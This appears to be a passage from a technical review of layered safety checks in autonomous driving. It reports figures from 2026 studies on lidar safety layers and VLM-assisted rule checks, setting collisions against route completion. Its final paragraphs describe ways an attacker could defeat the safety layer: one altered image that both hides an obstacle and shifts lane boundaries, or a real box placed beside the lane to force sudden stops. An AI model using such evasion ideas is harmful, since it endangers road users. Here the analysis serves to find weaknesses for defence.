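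The lidar layer can be much more disruptive. When Bansal and colleagues (2026) placed a harmless obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in only 10% of runs, down from 100%, because the safety layer had no lane positions and braked for the obstacle. With lane positions from the driving model, the layer could respond to most such obstacles by releasing the accelerator, and the car finished its route in 70% of runs.

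Using those lane positions weakens the separation between the two layers. The paper treats lane detection as independent because its output doesn't feed the obstacle detector. But both outputs come from the same driving model and the same sensors, so one altered image might both hide an obstacle and shift the lane boundary. The safety layer could then place a real obstacle in the next lane and fail to brake. The paper's guarantee excludes cases where both outputs are wrong, which are the cases an attacker would look for.

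*AutoAgent0* (2026) measures the same trade-off on difficult simulated routes with no attack. Its rule check scores each proposed path on criteria including collisions, lane keeping and progress. Adding the check to the SparseDriveV2 planner cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of successful routes fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. In a separate comparison, a simpler rule that braked whenever the safe distance was too short lowered success from 63.8% to 55.6%.

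Better information about the scene reduced both problems. Comparing camera and lidar detections, and using a VLM to check their meaning, lowered collisions to 0.050 per route and raised the success rate to 74.0%. Letting the VLM choose recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, raised the success rate to 83.4%, but collisions increased to 0.145 per route because the car no longer just stopped. Checking a set of paths took about 80 milliseconds on average, while the VLM's recovery decisions took seconds.

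An attacker who wants to block a road could put a real box beside the lane, and a lidar layer without lane information might stop every car that passes. On a motorway, an unexpected stop can cause a rear-end collision.
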